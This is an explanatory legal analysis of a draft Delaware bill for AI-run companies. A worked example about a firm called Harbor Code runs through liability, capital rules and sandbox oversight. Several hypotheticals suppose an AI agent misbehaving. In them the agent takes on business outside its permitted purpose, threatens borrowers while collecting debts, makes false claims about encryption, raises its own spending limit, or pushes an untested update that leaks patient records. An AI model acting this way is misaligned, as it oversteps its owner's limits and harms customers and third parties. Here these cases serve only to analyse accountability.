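Suppose Harbor Code's stated purpose is to write, test and maintain software for Delaware businesses, and a customer offers the company $3,000 a month to run the customer's payroll. Writing payroll software would fit the statement, but paying the customer's staff probably would not. The AI agent would have to decline or ask Joan to amend the statement, because only the member can do so. During the trial, she would also have to stay within the application the committee approved.

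If the agent took the payroll work anyway, a court could dissolve Harbor Code, and Harbor Software could lose its protection from liability if it knew or should have known. It is less clear whether the payroll contract would be valid. Section 81-103 treats outsiders as knowing everything in an AIC's filings, so the customer could not easily claim to have been unaware of the limit. Section 81-802 protects the contracts of an AIC that has failed to pay its annual tax, but no similar clause protects contracts outside the stated purpose. Delaware's corporation statute has such a clause because companies used to escape bad bargains by arguing that they had exceeded their powers. Without one, a judge would have to rely on general legal principles.

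### A single owner

Unlike an LLC, an AIC can have only one member. Under § 81-502, Harbor Software could therefore sell only its whole interest, and the buyer would take on its obligations. An investor who wanted 10% of the business would have to buy 10% of Harbor Software instead. The rule makes clear who must fund an AIC without limiting how many people can profit from it.

Section 81-201 also bars one AIC from owning another. Otherwise one AIC could own a second, which could own a third, with the nearest human several companies away. The ban covers only direct ownership. Harbor Code could, if its stated purpose allowed, own an ordinary LLC that owned a second AIC, though during the trial the Sandbox Committee would have to approve it.

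If the AIC's owner, Harbor Software, dissolved or went bankrupt, it would automatically stop being the member, and an AIC with no member must close. By contrast, the Delaware Code lets the members of an LLC agree that a member's bankruptcy will not end its membership.

The AIC's $1,000 annual tax is also higher than the LLC tax, which rose from $300 to $400 in January 2026, according to the accounting firm Withum. Joan needs both companies for the trial, so she would pay $1,400 a year. Harbor Software must put enough cash into the AIC at the start to meet the draft's financial test, whereas the sole member of an LLC does not have to contribute anything.

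### The operating agreement

An operating agreement is a company's private rulebook. For an AIC, § 81-205 adds a new requirement that the agreement summarize the AI agent's "structure, abilities, and training". Joan might write that Harbor Code's manager is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that can write code, negotiate contracts and pay invoices, and that its developer trained it on public text and code.

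The draft does not specify how detailed this summary must be. The member can change the AI agent without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct. If Joan named the exact version of the model, she would have to amend the agreement at every upgrade. If she wrote only "a large language model that writes software", she would almost never have to amend it, but a judge would learn very little from the summary about what had been running the company. Many owners would rent an agent from an AI developer, which might keep the details of its training secret and update it without notice, so their summaries could become wrong without their knowing.

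Section 81-206 binds the AI agent to the operating agreement, but only the AIC and its member can enforce the agreement. Under the Delaware Code, an LLC's agreement can set penalties for a manager who breaks it, such as the loss of a bonus, but these would not work on software. If Joan wanted a $10,000 spending limit, she would have to make sure the agent could not exceed it.

The LLC statute is meant to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", according to the text published by Counsel Stack (2026), a legal database. The draft bill instead lists 11 things that an AIC's operating agreement may not do, such as add a second member, change the stated purpose or alter the management rules in § 81-301. But the list does not stop an owner from letting the AI agent amend the agreement, so a careless owner could let the agent raise its own spending limit.

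### The first contract

Section 81-301 makes the AI agent the AIC's legal agent, so contracts the agent signs for the business would bind Harbor Code. In an LLC, every member and manager can sign for the company by default. Under § 81-302, owning an AIC does not by itself give a member that authority, so Harbor Software could own all of Harbor Code and still be unable to sign a customer contract for it.

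Section 8007 allows an AIC to test its service only with counterparties, which must be entities. A dental practice in Dover that wanted an online booking system from an AIC would therefore need to be a company or partnership, and a dentist who worked under her own name could not be a customer.

Before dealing with the practice, Harbor Code must give it a notice under § 8008. The notice must identify Harbor Software, disclose the liability shield, give the expected end date of the test, explain how to complain and state that Delaware does not endorse the service. The required disclosures do not include a plain statement that an AI agent runs the company. The practice might work that out from the letters "AIC" or a description of the test, and the Sandbox Committee could require a clearer warning.

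The AI agent offers to build the system for $12,000, the practice accepts, and the agent signs electronically. Section 81-301 would then require the agent to document "any action" it takes in a signed record. The LLC statute imposes no such general duty. It also lets a manager keep trade secrets from the members, while § 81-705 would give an AIC's member access to every record.

Section 81-301 does not make clear how much the agent must record under "any action." To build the booking system, the agent might open 400 files, run 2,000 tests and send 30 emails. A log containing only the contract would omit an email promising a feature that the system lacks. Joan could search a log of everything, but she could not read it all. Chapter 80 has a broader rule during the trial, which counts everything the AI agent receives or produces as a record. The owner must keep the business records of the test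 for at least two years after it leaves the program.

The log would also depend on the AI agent's own account. If the agent misread an invoice, its log entry would probably repeat the mistake, and § 81-301 does not require a person or a second system to check the entry. A gap in the log would break the law, so officials could suspend the trial. The gap probably would not make the owner liable for the company's debts, because a lapse in formalities is not a sufficient reason under § 81-303.

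### The owner's powers and the question of lawsuits

Although the AI agent would run the business day to day, the draft gives several larger decisions to the member.

| Decision | AIC under the draft bill | LLC with an appointed manager |
|---|---|---|
| Signing customer contracts | AI agent (§ 81-301) | Manager or any member, unless the agreement differs |
| Paying profits to the owner | AI agent or member, if enough capital remains (§§ 81-406 and 81-407) | As the agreement provides |
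| Amending the certificate | Member (§§ 81-111 and 81-202) | Manager or another authorized person |
| Retraining the AI agent | Member (§ 81-205) | No equivalent |
| Suing in the company's name | Member only (§ 81-702) | Usually the manager |
| Closing the company voluntarily | Member (§ 81-601) | Members, unless the agreement differs |

Under § 81-405, the member would owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care, meaning it must not put its own interests ahead of the company's or neglect the company's affairs. In an LLC with an appointed manager, the manager normally owes these duties, rather than a passive owner. The draft does not expressly place them on the AI agent, although the general law of agency might.

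The rule on lawsuits conflicts with what the plan's supporters have said publicly. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue and be sued "at the agent's direction", and The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* repeated this. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file and defend lawsuits.

Suppose the dental practice takes the booking system and never pays. The AI agent could send reminders and stop work, but it could not take the practice to court. Although § 81-204 gives the AIC the capacity to sue, § 81-702 provides that "only the member may initiate and maintain an action" to enforce the company's rights. Joan would have to decide whether to sue on behalf of Harbor Software.

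The supporters are more accurate about defending lawsuits, because § 81-702 does not cover claims against the AIC. If the practice sued over a faulty system, the AI agent could hire a lawyer and negotiate a settlement. It might still need Joan's approval to counterclaim for the unpaid $12,000, since that would enforce the company's own rights. The supporters may have been speaking loosely, but if the bill passed in its present form, a court would apply its wording over their descriptions. The restriction has a practical benefit, because software could prepare thousands of weak claims in a day, and a person would have to approve them before they reached a court.

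### Replacing the AI agent

Joan could probably replace the AI agent whenever she wanted, but no clause gives her that power directly. Section 81-102 defines the manager as the agent that the member has designated, and § 81-205 lets the member change its abilities and training. Neither provides for dismissing an agent that still works. She could switch it off, but that would leave Harbor Code without a manager. Harbor Software would have had to swear in its application that it could switch the agent off.

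Section 81-301 gives the member 30 days to designate a new AI agent and requires the member to run the company in the meantime. The same rule would apply if a developer withdrew the model that Harbor Code relied on. Joan could probably finish one booking system herself, but if the agent had been handling 3,000 contracts, she would need staff she might never have hired. The draft does not require an owner to show that it could take over.

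The members of an LLC can dismiss a bad manager and run the business themselves for as long as they like. Joan could not do this with an AIC, even if she found that people did the work better. If Harbor Code went 30 days without an AI agent, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve it. To keep human managers, she would have to move the business into an ordinary company, such as Harbor Software.

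## Who would pay for harm done by an AI-run company

Suppose Joan's AIC, Harbor Code, sells its booking system to 40 dental practices. One night its AI agent installs an update that exposes the records of 30,000 patients. Thieves borrow money in the names of 3,000 of them, at a cost of $1,000 each. The practices lose another $2 million in missed appointments and repairs, bringing the total damage to $5 million.

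The practices and patients could bring claims against Harbor Code, the LLC that owns it (Harbor Software), or whoever built the agent. Comer's central allegation is about the owner. Under the draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly, claims against Harbor Code would be fairly easy to prove, but it might have little money to pay them. Claims against the owner would depend on clauses that leave gaps and in one place seem to contradict each other.

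### What the company would owe

Petrin (2026) notes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that a company can already be liable for AI-related harm to outsiders. The draft would add two presumptions that make claims for such harm easier to win.

Many claims depend on what the defendant knew. Suppose Harbor Code's AI agent told the practices that the booking system encrypted patients' records, and it didn't. To prove fraud, the practices would normally have to show that someone at the company knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Harbor Code couldn't defend itself by saying that software has no knowledge in the legal sense, because Section 81-103(e) presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The agent wrote the code, so it could have worked out that the records were not encrypted.

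The phrase "can derive" covers a lot. A human programmer who has never read about a security flaw does not know about it, but an AI model trained on much of the public internet might identify it if asked the right question, so a court could presume that Harbor Code knew. A company can usually rebut a presumption with evidence, but it is hard to prove that a model could not have worked something out. Joan could ask the model again, but it might answer differently on another day, or its developer might have replaced it.

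Section 81-103(f) presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences "reasonably foreseeable to an ordinarily prudent individual". For example, a careful engineer would foresee that an untested update might expose records. If a human engineer released the update anyway, a court would probably call it negligence, but if an AI agent did so, the court would start by presuming that the agent exposed the records on purpose.

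That would help the patients, because courts can award extra damages for deliberate harm. But they could also collect less, because liability insurance usually excludes harm that the insured party intended, and an insurer might cite the presumption and refuse to pay.

Neither presumption applies to the member. Harbor Code could be presumed to know about a flaw that Harbor Software had never heard of, and this difference affects several rules on when an owner must pay.

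### What protects the owner

Under the basic rule of limited liability in section 81-303(a), an AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone, and the member does not owe them "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". Section 18-303 of Delaware's LLC statute has almost the same wording. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, a commentary on a website about insurance for company directors, describes the AIC as giving owners the same kind of limited liability as a more traditional company, which is accurate for this clause.

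Section 81-303(c) goes further. It prevents claimants from making the member pay solely because the AIC was the member's instrument, or because it was the member's agent under the law of agency. The member has this protection only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harmful act took place. An AIC must pass five tests to qualify:

- It can continue as a going concern, which means it is not about to fail.
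- It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities plus the minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, which depend on a later event, such as losing a lawsuit.
- Its cash and safe short-term securities at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The draft gives no figure for the minimum capital amount. An accountant could check the last two tests in an afternoon. Lawyers would argue most about whether an AIC had enough capital for its business. The patients might say that a company with 30,000 people's records should have held millions. Harbor Software could reply that the Sandbox Committee had approved the AIC's finances, because applicants must prove that an AIC will be adequately capitalized. A fair judge would ask how much a sensible owner would have set aside before the accident, since almost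 any company looks underfunded after a big enough one.

The draft's protection against agency claims could be more valuable to the owner of an AIC than to the owner of an ordinary company, because such claims are more likely to succeed against an AIC's owner. If a human manager runs an LLC, the owner can usually point out that the manager made the decisions. But Harbor Software chose the AI agent, set its goals and can change its training. A lawyer could argue that this control makes Harbor a principal, which must pay for its agent's mistakes.

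But the protection may not cover every case. Delaware judges normally want evidence of fraud or injustice, as well as control, before they pierce the veil. A claimant who had both could argue that the case did not rest "solely" on the AIC being an instrument. Section 81-105 would help the claimant, because it keeps general principles of law and fairness in force wherever they are consistent with the statute. This wording gives some support to the doubts of Ann Lipton, the law professor whom Jenkins cited.

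### When the owner would have to pay

Even if the AIC has plenty of money, § 81-303(d) makes the member liable if it used the company for fraud or for any "willful violation of law". The draft defines "willful" to include a person who "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, so carelessness could be enough, even though the word usually suggests that someone broke the law on purpose.

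This definition matters in cases like that of the lender whose debt-collecting AI agent learns that threats work. If collections tripled in a week and borrowers began to complain, a judge could easily find that the lender should have known about the threats. The lender's best defense would be to argue, based on the word "used", that it used the AIC to collect debts and that the agent began making threats without being told to.

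The draft also doesn't specify whose knowledge makes a violation willful. Its definition refers to "the person committing the violation". If that person is the AIC, the presumption of knowledge applies, and almost any violation would be willful, because a model trained on public text can probably work out what the law prohibits. If that person is the member, a claimant must show what the member knew or should have known. The second reading seems more natural, since the exception is about how the member used the company, but a court could adopt either.

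The member would also be liable if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the AIC's stated purpose, such as the payroll work that a customer offered Harbor Code. But an AI agent works without routine supervision, so it is unclear how closely the member would have to watch it. Joan might reasonably miss one customer's payroll among 3,000 software contracts, but she could not reasonably miss payroll work that brought in half the revenue, because the member has access to every company record.

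Section 81-303(d) does not specify what the member would be liable for. Suppose Harbor Software knew about the payroll contract, which went well, and the faulty update then caused the $5 million loss. Read literally, the section could make Harbor Software liable for the entire loss because of the payroll contract. A court would probably require a connection between the misconduct and the loss, although the text does not require one.

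Claimants could avoid these problems by suing the owner for its own conduct, which § 81-302(c) allows. Courts already take this approach to ordinary companies. MGM Law's *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation* explains that members can remain liable for their own independent obligations, and that such a case may not involve veil piercing. If Harbor Software's staff had ignored three emails warning that updates were leaking records, the patients could sue it for negligence. If Joan, who built the agent, had skipped a security test that a careful programmer would have run, the patients could sue her too, which would put her own savings at risk.

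The draft would make evidence of such conduct easier to find. The AI agent must record its actions, and § 81-404 requires the member to keep signed records of its own actions. An owner of an ordinary company might tell a manager to skip the testing without putting it in writing, but the owner of an AIC would have to write down and sign that instruction. The Innovation Attorney suggests that the agent's log could become the evidence that "unravels the shield". The newsletter also treats the log and the notice to customers as conditions of the owner's protection, but § 81-303 does not include either.

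### How the protection compares with an ordinary LLC's

An ordinary LLC already protects its owners well. The legal news site JD Supra describes a Chancery case, Cornell Glasgow v. Nichols, in which Vice Chancellor Laster held that creditors could not make a company's owners liable for its debts merely because the parties had shared the risk unequally. A creditor that had failed to protect itself in its contract could not normally ask the court to protect it afterwards. Laster is now a member of the sandbox subcommittee.

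The draft gives an AIC's owner more protection than the LLC statute on one point and less on several others.

| Issue | AIC under the draft bill | Ordinary Delaware LLC | Better for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the company was the owner's agent or instrument | Mostly blocked if the AIC has enough capital | Possible, though it rarely succeeds | AIC |
| Money the owner must put in | Enough to pass five tests, at the start and later | Only what the owner has promised | LLC |
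| Creditors' right to enforce that duty | Any creditor | Generally creditors who relied on the promise | LLC |
| Owner's careless use of the company to break the law | Can make the owner liable for the company's debts | Usually not enough for veil piercing | LLC |
| Business outside the stated purpose | Can make the owner liable | No equivalent rule | LLC |
| Paying out profits | Must leave the minimum capital in place | Must leave assets that cover the debts | LLC |

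The payout rules could keep more cash in an AIC than in an LLC. Suppose the minimum capital amount is $100,000. A company has $400,000 in assets, including $120,000 in cash, and owes $250,000. As an LLC, it could pay its owner all the cash without breaking the LLC statute's limit. As an AIC, it could pay out only $20,000 of the cash.

The creditors' right could matter even more. Under § 18-502(b) of the LLC statute, creditors can sometimes enforce an owner's promise to put money in, but the details are complicated. The legal website Delaware Litigation summarizes a decision that discusses them for ten pages. The draft bill simply lets a creditor of an AIC enforce the member's duty to contribute, which is much larger than an LLC owner's.

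### What would happen after a $5 million loss

Suppose Harbor Code had those same accounts on the night of the faulty update: $400,000 in assets, including $120,000 in cash, and $250,000 in debts. With a minimum capital amount of $100,000, it needed more than $350,000 in assets and at least $100,000 in cash, so it passed both tests. Assume that it also passed the other three, and that Harbor Software had done nothing wrong.

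The update adds $5 million in claims, so Harbor Code now owes $5.25 million. If all its creditors share its assets in proportion to what they are owed, each gets about 7.6 cents per dollar. A patient who lost $1,000 would receive $76. If a bank had first claim on $150,000 of the assets, the other creditors would get about 4.9 cents per dollar.

Harbor Software may also have to add money. Section 81-402(b) requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". To pass the test after the accident, Harbor Code would need assets greater than its debts plus the minimum capital amount, which together come to $5.35 million. It has $400,000, so Harbor Software would have to contribute more than $4.95 million. Section 81-403(c) lets a creditor enforce this duty on the company's behalf. The practices and patients would then be paid in full, and the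 owner would have almost no limited liability.

No court has interpreted these clauses, so this is an inference from their wording. The literal reading has considerable support. The duty to contribute has no upper limit or exception for accidents, and the member's own "inability to perform" does not excuse it. The member would owe the money to the AIC, so a lawyer could argue that the practices and patients were enforcing the member's duty to fund the AIC, which is separate from the AIC's debt to them.

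A narrower reading would require the owner to keep the business funded while it operates, but not to cover every loss it causes. Section 81-303(a) supports this reading because it protects the owner from paying the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Model statutes for LLCs use the same phrase to stop creditors from collecting a company's debts by making its owners contribute money to it. Section 81-601 also lets a court close an AIC for lack of capital, which would seldom be necessary if the owner always had to replace lost capital. And § 81-604(d) limits what claimants can collect from the owner of a dissolved AIC to the money the owner received after the dissolution.

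The narrower reading is more likely to succeed, because the literal one would defeat the main purpose of the shield. Creditors could still use their right to enforce contributions to demand an initial payment that the owner had never made, or a shortfall that existed before the accident.

Still, the literal reading is plausible enough to worry an owner. If the practices and patients had a one-in-five chance of winning $4.95 million from Harbor Software, their claim would be worth about $990,000 on average, more than twice Harbor Code's total assets. A claim of that value would give them considerable power in settlement talks.

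### If the company had less cash

Now suppose Harbor Code had the same $400,000 in assets, but only $80,000 of it was in cash. It would fail the cash test despite being just as wealthy, and Harbor Software would lose its protection against the agency argument.

This could happen if a customer paid a $40,000 invoice a week late. It could also happen if Harbor Code had $120,000 in the bank but had pledged $40,000 of it to a lender, because the draft does not count pledged deposits as cash. A $20,000 shortfall could therefore expose the owner to a dispute over $5 million.

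Failing the test would not automatically make Harbor Software liable. The claimants would still have to prove that Harbor Software controlled Harbor Code as a principal controls an agent, or that a court should pierce the veil. If they could prove neither, they might recover only the $20,000 missing from Harbor Code's cash, which Harbor Software had a duty to supply if Harbor Code could not raise it by selling something.

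Both sides would need to know how much cash the company held when the harmful act occurred. If the agent wrote the faulty code in March and installed it in May, they would also argue about which date counted.

### If the owner had little money

Suppose Harbor Software has $110,000 and no debts of its own. Even if a court read the duty to contribute literally and ordered Harbor Software to add $4.95 million, the company could pay only $110,000. Harbor Code's creditors would then share $510,000 and receive about 9.7 cents per dollar, instead of 7.6.

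Joan would not have to make up the difference, because Harbor Software is an LLC and protects her from its debts. To collect from her, the practices and patients would have to show that she was personally at fault or persuade a court to pierce Harbor's veil too. The exceptions for careless lawbreaking and business outside the stated purpose have the same weakness, because they apply to the member, which during the trial would always be a company or another legal entity.

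A large AI developer that owned an AIC directly might face a claim for the full $4.95 million, so its lawyers would probably advise it to set up a small LLC to be the member instead.

The draft only partly settles who would pay. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized themselves, but the five tests describe an AIC's finances, and the draft does not require the owner to keep passing them. The Sandbox Committee can attach conditions to an approval, so it could solve the problem by asking a wealthy parent company for a guarantee, but it would not have to.

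### Profits and legal costs

The owner could also keep most of what it had already earned. Suppose Harbor Code had paid Harbor Software $600,000 in profits over the two years before the accident, and each payment had left the company with enough capital. The practices and patients normally could not recover any of that money.

They might have a claim to a payment made after the update but before anyone noticed the leak. Harbor Code faced a large liability by then, so the payment could have broken the rule on payouts. But § 81-408 makes a member return an improper payment only if the member knew the payment broke the rule. Harbor Code might be presumed to know about the leak because its agent could have detected it, while Harbor Software could truthfully say it did not know.

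Harbor Software might even become a creditor of Harbor Code. Section 81-704 requires an AIC to reimburse its member for costs the member incurs because of its role, unless they arise from the member's disloyalty or carelessness toward the company or from an improper payout. The AIC may also advance the member's legal fees. If Harbor Code advanced $100,000 for Harbor Software's defense, most of Harbor Code's cash would be gone before the patients won their case.

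### People who never dealt with the company

The 40 practices chose to buy from Harbor Code. They would have received a notice about the owner's protection from liability, and could have asked for a lower price, an insurance policy or a guarantee from Harbor Software. The patients had no such chance, and many would never have heard of Harbor Code.

The draft has stronger protections for counterparties than for other people. Applicants must describe the risks to the public and to people who are not counterparties. But when the Sandbox Committee decides on an application, § 8006(e) requires it to consider whether the plan protects "a counterparty" if the test fails, with no similar requirement for anyone else. If a test fails early, § 8010(b) requires the owner to report what it did to make sure no counterparty was harmed, but not what it did to protect others.

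The patients might be able to sue their dentists, who chose the system and were responsible for the records. That would move some of the loss to the practices, which would then have to try to recover it from Harbor Code. If the AI agent had instead broken into the network of a hospital with no connection to the company, the hospital or its insurer would bear whatever Harbor Code could not pay.

Strangers face the same risk from any company that runs out of money. An AI agent could increase the risk because it can repeat one mistake across all its customers in minutes. A human engineer updating 40 practices one at a time might notice the problem at the third.

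### Claims against the developer

If Harbor Code had rented its AI agent from a large developer, the practices and patients could try to sue the developer. The draft protects developers only if they own the AIC. The developer's contract with Harbor Code would probably limit the developer's liability to Harbor Code, but the patients never agreed to that contract.

Anyone suing the developer would need to prove that the agent was defective or that the developer had been negligent, and the presumptions of knowledge and intent would not help them. The presumption of intent might even help the developer, who could argue that the agent's deliberate act, rather than a flaw in its design, caused the harm. A court might well reject this argument, since the developer designed the agent, but the draft does not rule it out. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely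 financial, so a patient whose identity was stolen might have a weaker case than someone who was physically injured.

### Insurance

An AIC may buy insurance under § 81-704, but it doesn't have to. A policy that covered the faulty update could have paid the whole $5 million, while the minimum capital in this example would have covered 2% of it.

Insurance for harm done by AI was available before Delaware drafted the bill. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had raised $15 million and was working with large insurers, which would offer policies to companies that met its safety standards. The D&O Diary expects AI-run companies to be an entirely new challenge for insurers that cover directors and officers. An AI-run company would have neither. The Sandbox Committee could require insurance as a condition of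 approval. This could keep out firms that no insurer would accept, but it might also make the trial more expensive for small firms.

### The arguments for and against the shield

Supporters say the AIC would make it easier to hold someone responsible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that it would make an agent's actions traceable and keep "capital tied to liability". They warn that without a legal home in the United States, businesses run by AI agents will move offshore and use anonymous systems that no court can reach.

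The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the AIC. If the alternative is an agent that runs on a foreign server with no known owner, the patients would be much better off with Harbor Code, because they would know whom to sue and could collect at least some money. But someone who wants to stay hidden would have no reason to form an AIC, which must disclose its owner and hold cash.

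A more likely alternative is for Joan to run the agent through Harbor Software, which injured people could already sue but which could hold as little as $500. An AIC would have to hold more, so they would probably be somewhat better off with one. If a large bank deploys an agent itself and the agent causes a loss, however, the injured party can sue the bank, which has far more money than any AIC is likely to hold. Spotlight Delaware reported that Callahan, who led the subcommittee, said nobody is clearly accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong, but that does not fit the case of the bank.

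Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot. Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, had compared the AIC to "any limited liability company" in comments to Spotlight Delaware. The comparison partly answers Baker's criticism, because the draft is stricter with owners than LLC law is on capital, payouts and careless lawbreaking.

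It does not explain why owners need extra protection against agency claims. Zeberkiewicz said that the shield would be the incentive for companies to join the trial. There is also a reasonable argument for some protection, because an owner who chose and trained an AI agent might otherwise be responsible for everything it did, and few would volunteer on those terms. But that does not show that a company which can cause millions of dollars in damage should qualify by holding a small amount of cash, so Baker makes a good point about the justification.

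The law firm Fasken, in *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026), calls the exceptions to the shield "fairly limited". They are broader than that in one way, because an owner can lose its protection without breaking the law on purpose. But they do not cover a careful owner whose agent made an expensive mistake. Fasken also reports that critics see the AIC as a "solution in search of a problem", since people can already use AI agents inside companies run by humans. Supporters could reply that the law on such arrangements is uncertain and that a trial would settle some of it. Much of that trial could run without giving owners any new protection.

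### Whether owners could escape liability

Comer is right that an AIC could leave injured people unpaid while its owner kept the profits. If Harbor Software had followed the rules and the courts read the duty to contribute narrowly, the practices and patients would lose more than $4.6 million of their $5 million. But an ordinary LLC could have left them in the same position and might have held even less money.

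His allegation is weaker when it concerns bad actors. An owner who used an AIC to cheat or threaten people would have less protection than the owner of an LLC, and would leave more evidence. People who commit fraud are also personally liable for it, whatever kind of company they own. Their money would be hard to find, but that is a problem with fraud in general.

The allegation is stronger when it concerns AI companies. A developer that owned an AIC, kept enough cash in it and broke no laws would have a defense against agency claims that it would not have with an ordinary subsidiary. The developer could also put a small LLC between itself and the AIC, in case a court read the duty to contribute literally.

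The legislature could settle the largest uncertainty by stating in § 81-402 whether the duty to contribute covers claims for harm. If the duty covered them, wealthy companies would have little reason to own an AIC directly. Otherwise, injured people could rely on little more than the minimum capital amount, which the draft leaves the Secretary of State to set.

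## How the state would admit, supervise and close the companies

The draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly leaves many details to officials, including the minimum capital. Chapter 80 would put a new Sandbox Committee in charge of the trial. The committee would decide which companies could take part and which state laws they could ignore. The Secretary of State would run the program day to day as Sandbox Administrator.

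### The Sandbox Committee

The committee would have ten voting members.

| Voting member | How the person gets the seat |
|---|---|
| Secretary of State, who chairs the committee | By office; the governor appoints the Secretary |
| Attorney General | By office; voters elect the Attorney General |
| Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court | By office; serves a 12-year term |
| Chair of the AI Commission | By office; the Commission elects its chair |
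| Two Delaware lawyers | The governor appoints them |
| Two people with experience in developing or implementing AI | The governor appoints them |
| Two people with no stated qualifications | The Secretary of State appoints them |

Any decision needs six votes. The governor's four appointees, the Secretary and the Secretary's two appointees together have seven. The governor or the Secretary could dismiss any of those six appointees at will. If the seven voted together, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the Commission's chair could not stop them.

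Four legislators would also attend, without votes. In 2025 the Delaware Department of State said that leaders from the legislature would help oversee the sandbox. The legislature has one vote for now, because Krista Griffith, who chairs the AI Commission, is a state representative. But the Commission could elect a chair from outside the legislature.

The Chief Justice's seat is harder to justify. The Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission* already gives the Chief Justice or a designee a seat on the Commission, along with the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. But the Commission only makes recommendations, while the Sandbox Committee would decide individual companies' cases. A Chief Justice could vote to admit Joan's company, Harbor Code, and later hear an appeal in a lawsuit against it, because appeals from the Court of Chancery go to the Supreme Court.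 The Chief Justice could avoid this by staying out of the lawsuit or by sending a designee to the committee, although the draft lets the designee share the company's confidential records with the Chief Justice. Neither step would help much if someone challenged the program itself, because the head of the state's highest court would have helped run it.

### Applying for a place

Suppose Harbor Software, the LLC through which Joan owns Harbor Code, wants its AI agent to sell dental practices online booking and audits of their accounts. Section 8005 requires a separate application for each service. Each approval authorizes the applicant to create an AIC, so Joan would apparently need two, each with its own capital and annual tax.

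The application form would ask for:

- any convictions, court judgments or official investigations involving the applicant or its key staff
- the expected benefit to the public, and the risks to customers and to everyone else
- the applicant's plan for protecting data
- a testing plan, with estimated dates for entering and leaving the market
- a plan for closing the test on schedule, early by choice, or on the state's orders
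- every state law, regulation or licensing requirement the applicant wants waived
- proof that the applicant and the AIC would have enough capital

Harbor Software would also have to swear that it will report adverse events, open its records to audit and be able to terminate the AI agent. The draft does not require a demonstration. Joan could truthfully swear that she can switch the agent off, but that would protect the practices only if she noticed a problem in time.

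The applicant would write the whole risk assessment. The committee could demand an independent test of the agent before admitting the company, but the draft doesn't require one. Comer asked Delaware about its safety assessments, and under this draft the state could admit a company without doing an assessment of its own.

### The decision and the waivers

If Harbor Software filed on 1 March, the Secretary would have 10 business days to check the application, consult each agency whose rules it affected and make a recommendation. The committee would have to approve or deny it by 31 March, 30 calendar days after filing. It could extend that deadline by up to 30 days on its own, or by up to 60 with Harbor Software's agreement. The draft does not provide for automatic approval if the committee misses its deadline.

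For approval under Section 8006(e), the application must show that Harbor Software understands its service and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor and terminate it while protecting counterparties. The committee does not have to find that the benefits outweigh the risks, even though the form has questions about both.

Spotlight Delaware reported that applicants could ask for an exemption from any Delaware regulation. But the agency that administers a rule could refuse to waive it, and the committee would have to accept the refusal. For example, only licensed accountants may audit a company's accounts. If the accounting regulator did not approve a waiver, Harbor Code could still enter the trial, but its AI agent could not do audits alone. A waiver would also fail if the agency did not answer, because the draft requires the agency's approval.

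The veto has two weaknesses. It covers only laws that an agency administers or enforces, so nobody outside the committee could veto the waiver of a law that people enforce only through private lawsuits. The agency with the veto could also report to the Secretary, whose department includes the Division of Professional Regulation, which supports the state's licensing boards for accountants and many other occupations.

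Under Section 8003(d), participants would remain subject to Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws and to claims for damages, whatever the committee decided. A state committee also has no power to waive federal law.

### Whether an AIC could deal with individuals

The draft requires every counterparty in a test to be "an entity" and specifies that "'Entity' does not include an individual." Read literally, these clauses would limit the trial to dealings with other organizations.

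An entity can be a company, partnership, trust or government, so the city of Dover could hire Harbor Code but a resident of Dover could not. If Rosa's bakery were an AIC, it could supply bread to a restaurant but could not sell a cake to a walk-in customer. The rule would also prevent a test of a shop like Andon Market in San Francisco, whose customers are mostly individuals.

This could be one of the strongest safeguards in the draft. An AIC could not sell to individuals, lend to them or sign them up for anything, though it could still harm them indirectly, as in the dental patients' case.

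Officials have not said that the trial would bar AICs from dealing with individuals. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list what an AIC must tell its counterparties but do not say that individuals would be excluded. Callahan told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents' mistakes were a problem for "ordinary Delawareans and counterparties", but he was talking about transactions that already take place. Zeberkiewicz said an AIC could do anything a company can do, which suggests that it could sell to individuals, as most companies can.

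The drafters may have had consumers in mind, because an AIC must tell each counterparty that it can complain to the Attorney General about "a consumer protection matter", which would be odd to tell only organizations. But a court would probably follow the explicit definition of a counterparty as "an entity". If the legislature changed "an entity" to "a person", the trial would be open to consumers and the risk to the public would be much greater.

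### Supervision during the test

Harbor Software would have 24 months from when the Secretary issued a registration number to complete its test. Harbor Code would have to give each practice the required notice "before interacting" with it. If the AI agent emailed 500 practices to offer its booking system, any of them might become a customer, so the safe course would be to put the notice in every email.

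The notice must also include the registration number and mention the Court of Chancery's exclusive jurisdiction. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that counterparties would "know they are dealing with a temporary, autonomous entity", but the required notice discloses that the entity is temporary and not that it is autonomous.

Officials would depend mainly on the owner for information. Harbor Software would have to report adverse events promptly, but the draft leaves the committee to define "adverse event" later in its rules. The draft is clearer about data leaks, for which § 8010 requires a prompt report to the Secretary and to the Consumer Protection Unit of Delaware's Department of Justice. The Secretary could ask to see any record of the test, including everything the AI agent had received or produced, but she would not be required to review the records.

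The state could also lack money for supervision. The draft ties application fees to the cost of running the program and provides no other funding. If two supervisors cost $300,000 a year, they would cost $750,000 over 30 months. A fee of $3,000 would cover that if 250 companies applied, but with only 25 applications the fee would have to be $30,000. The state would then have to charge small firms high fees, supervise less or find the money elsewhere.

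### Suspension and dissolution

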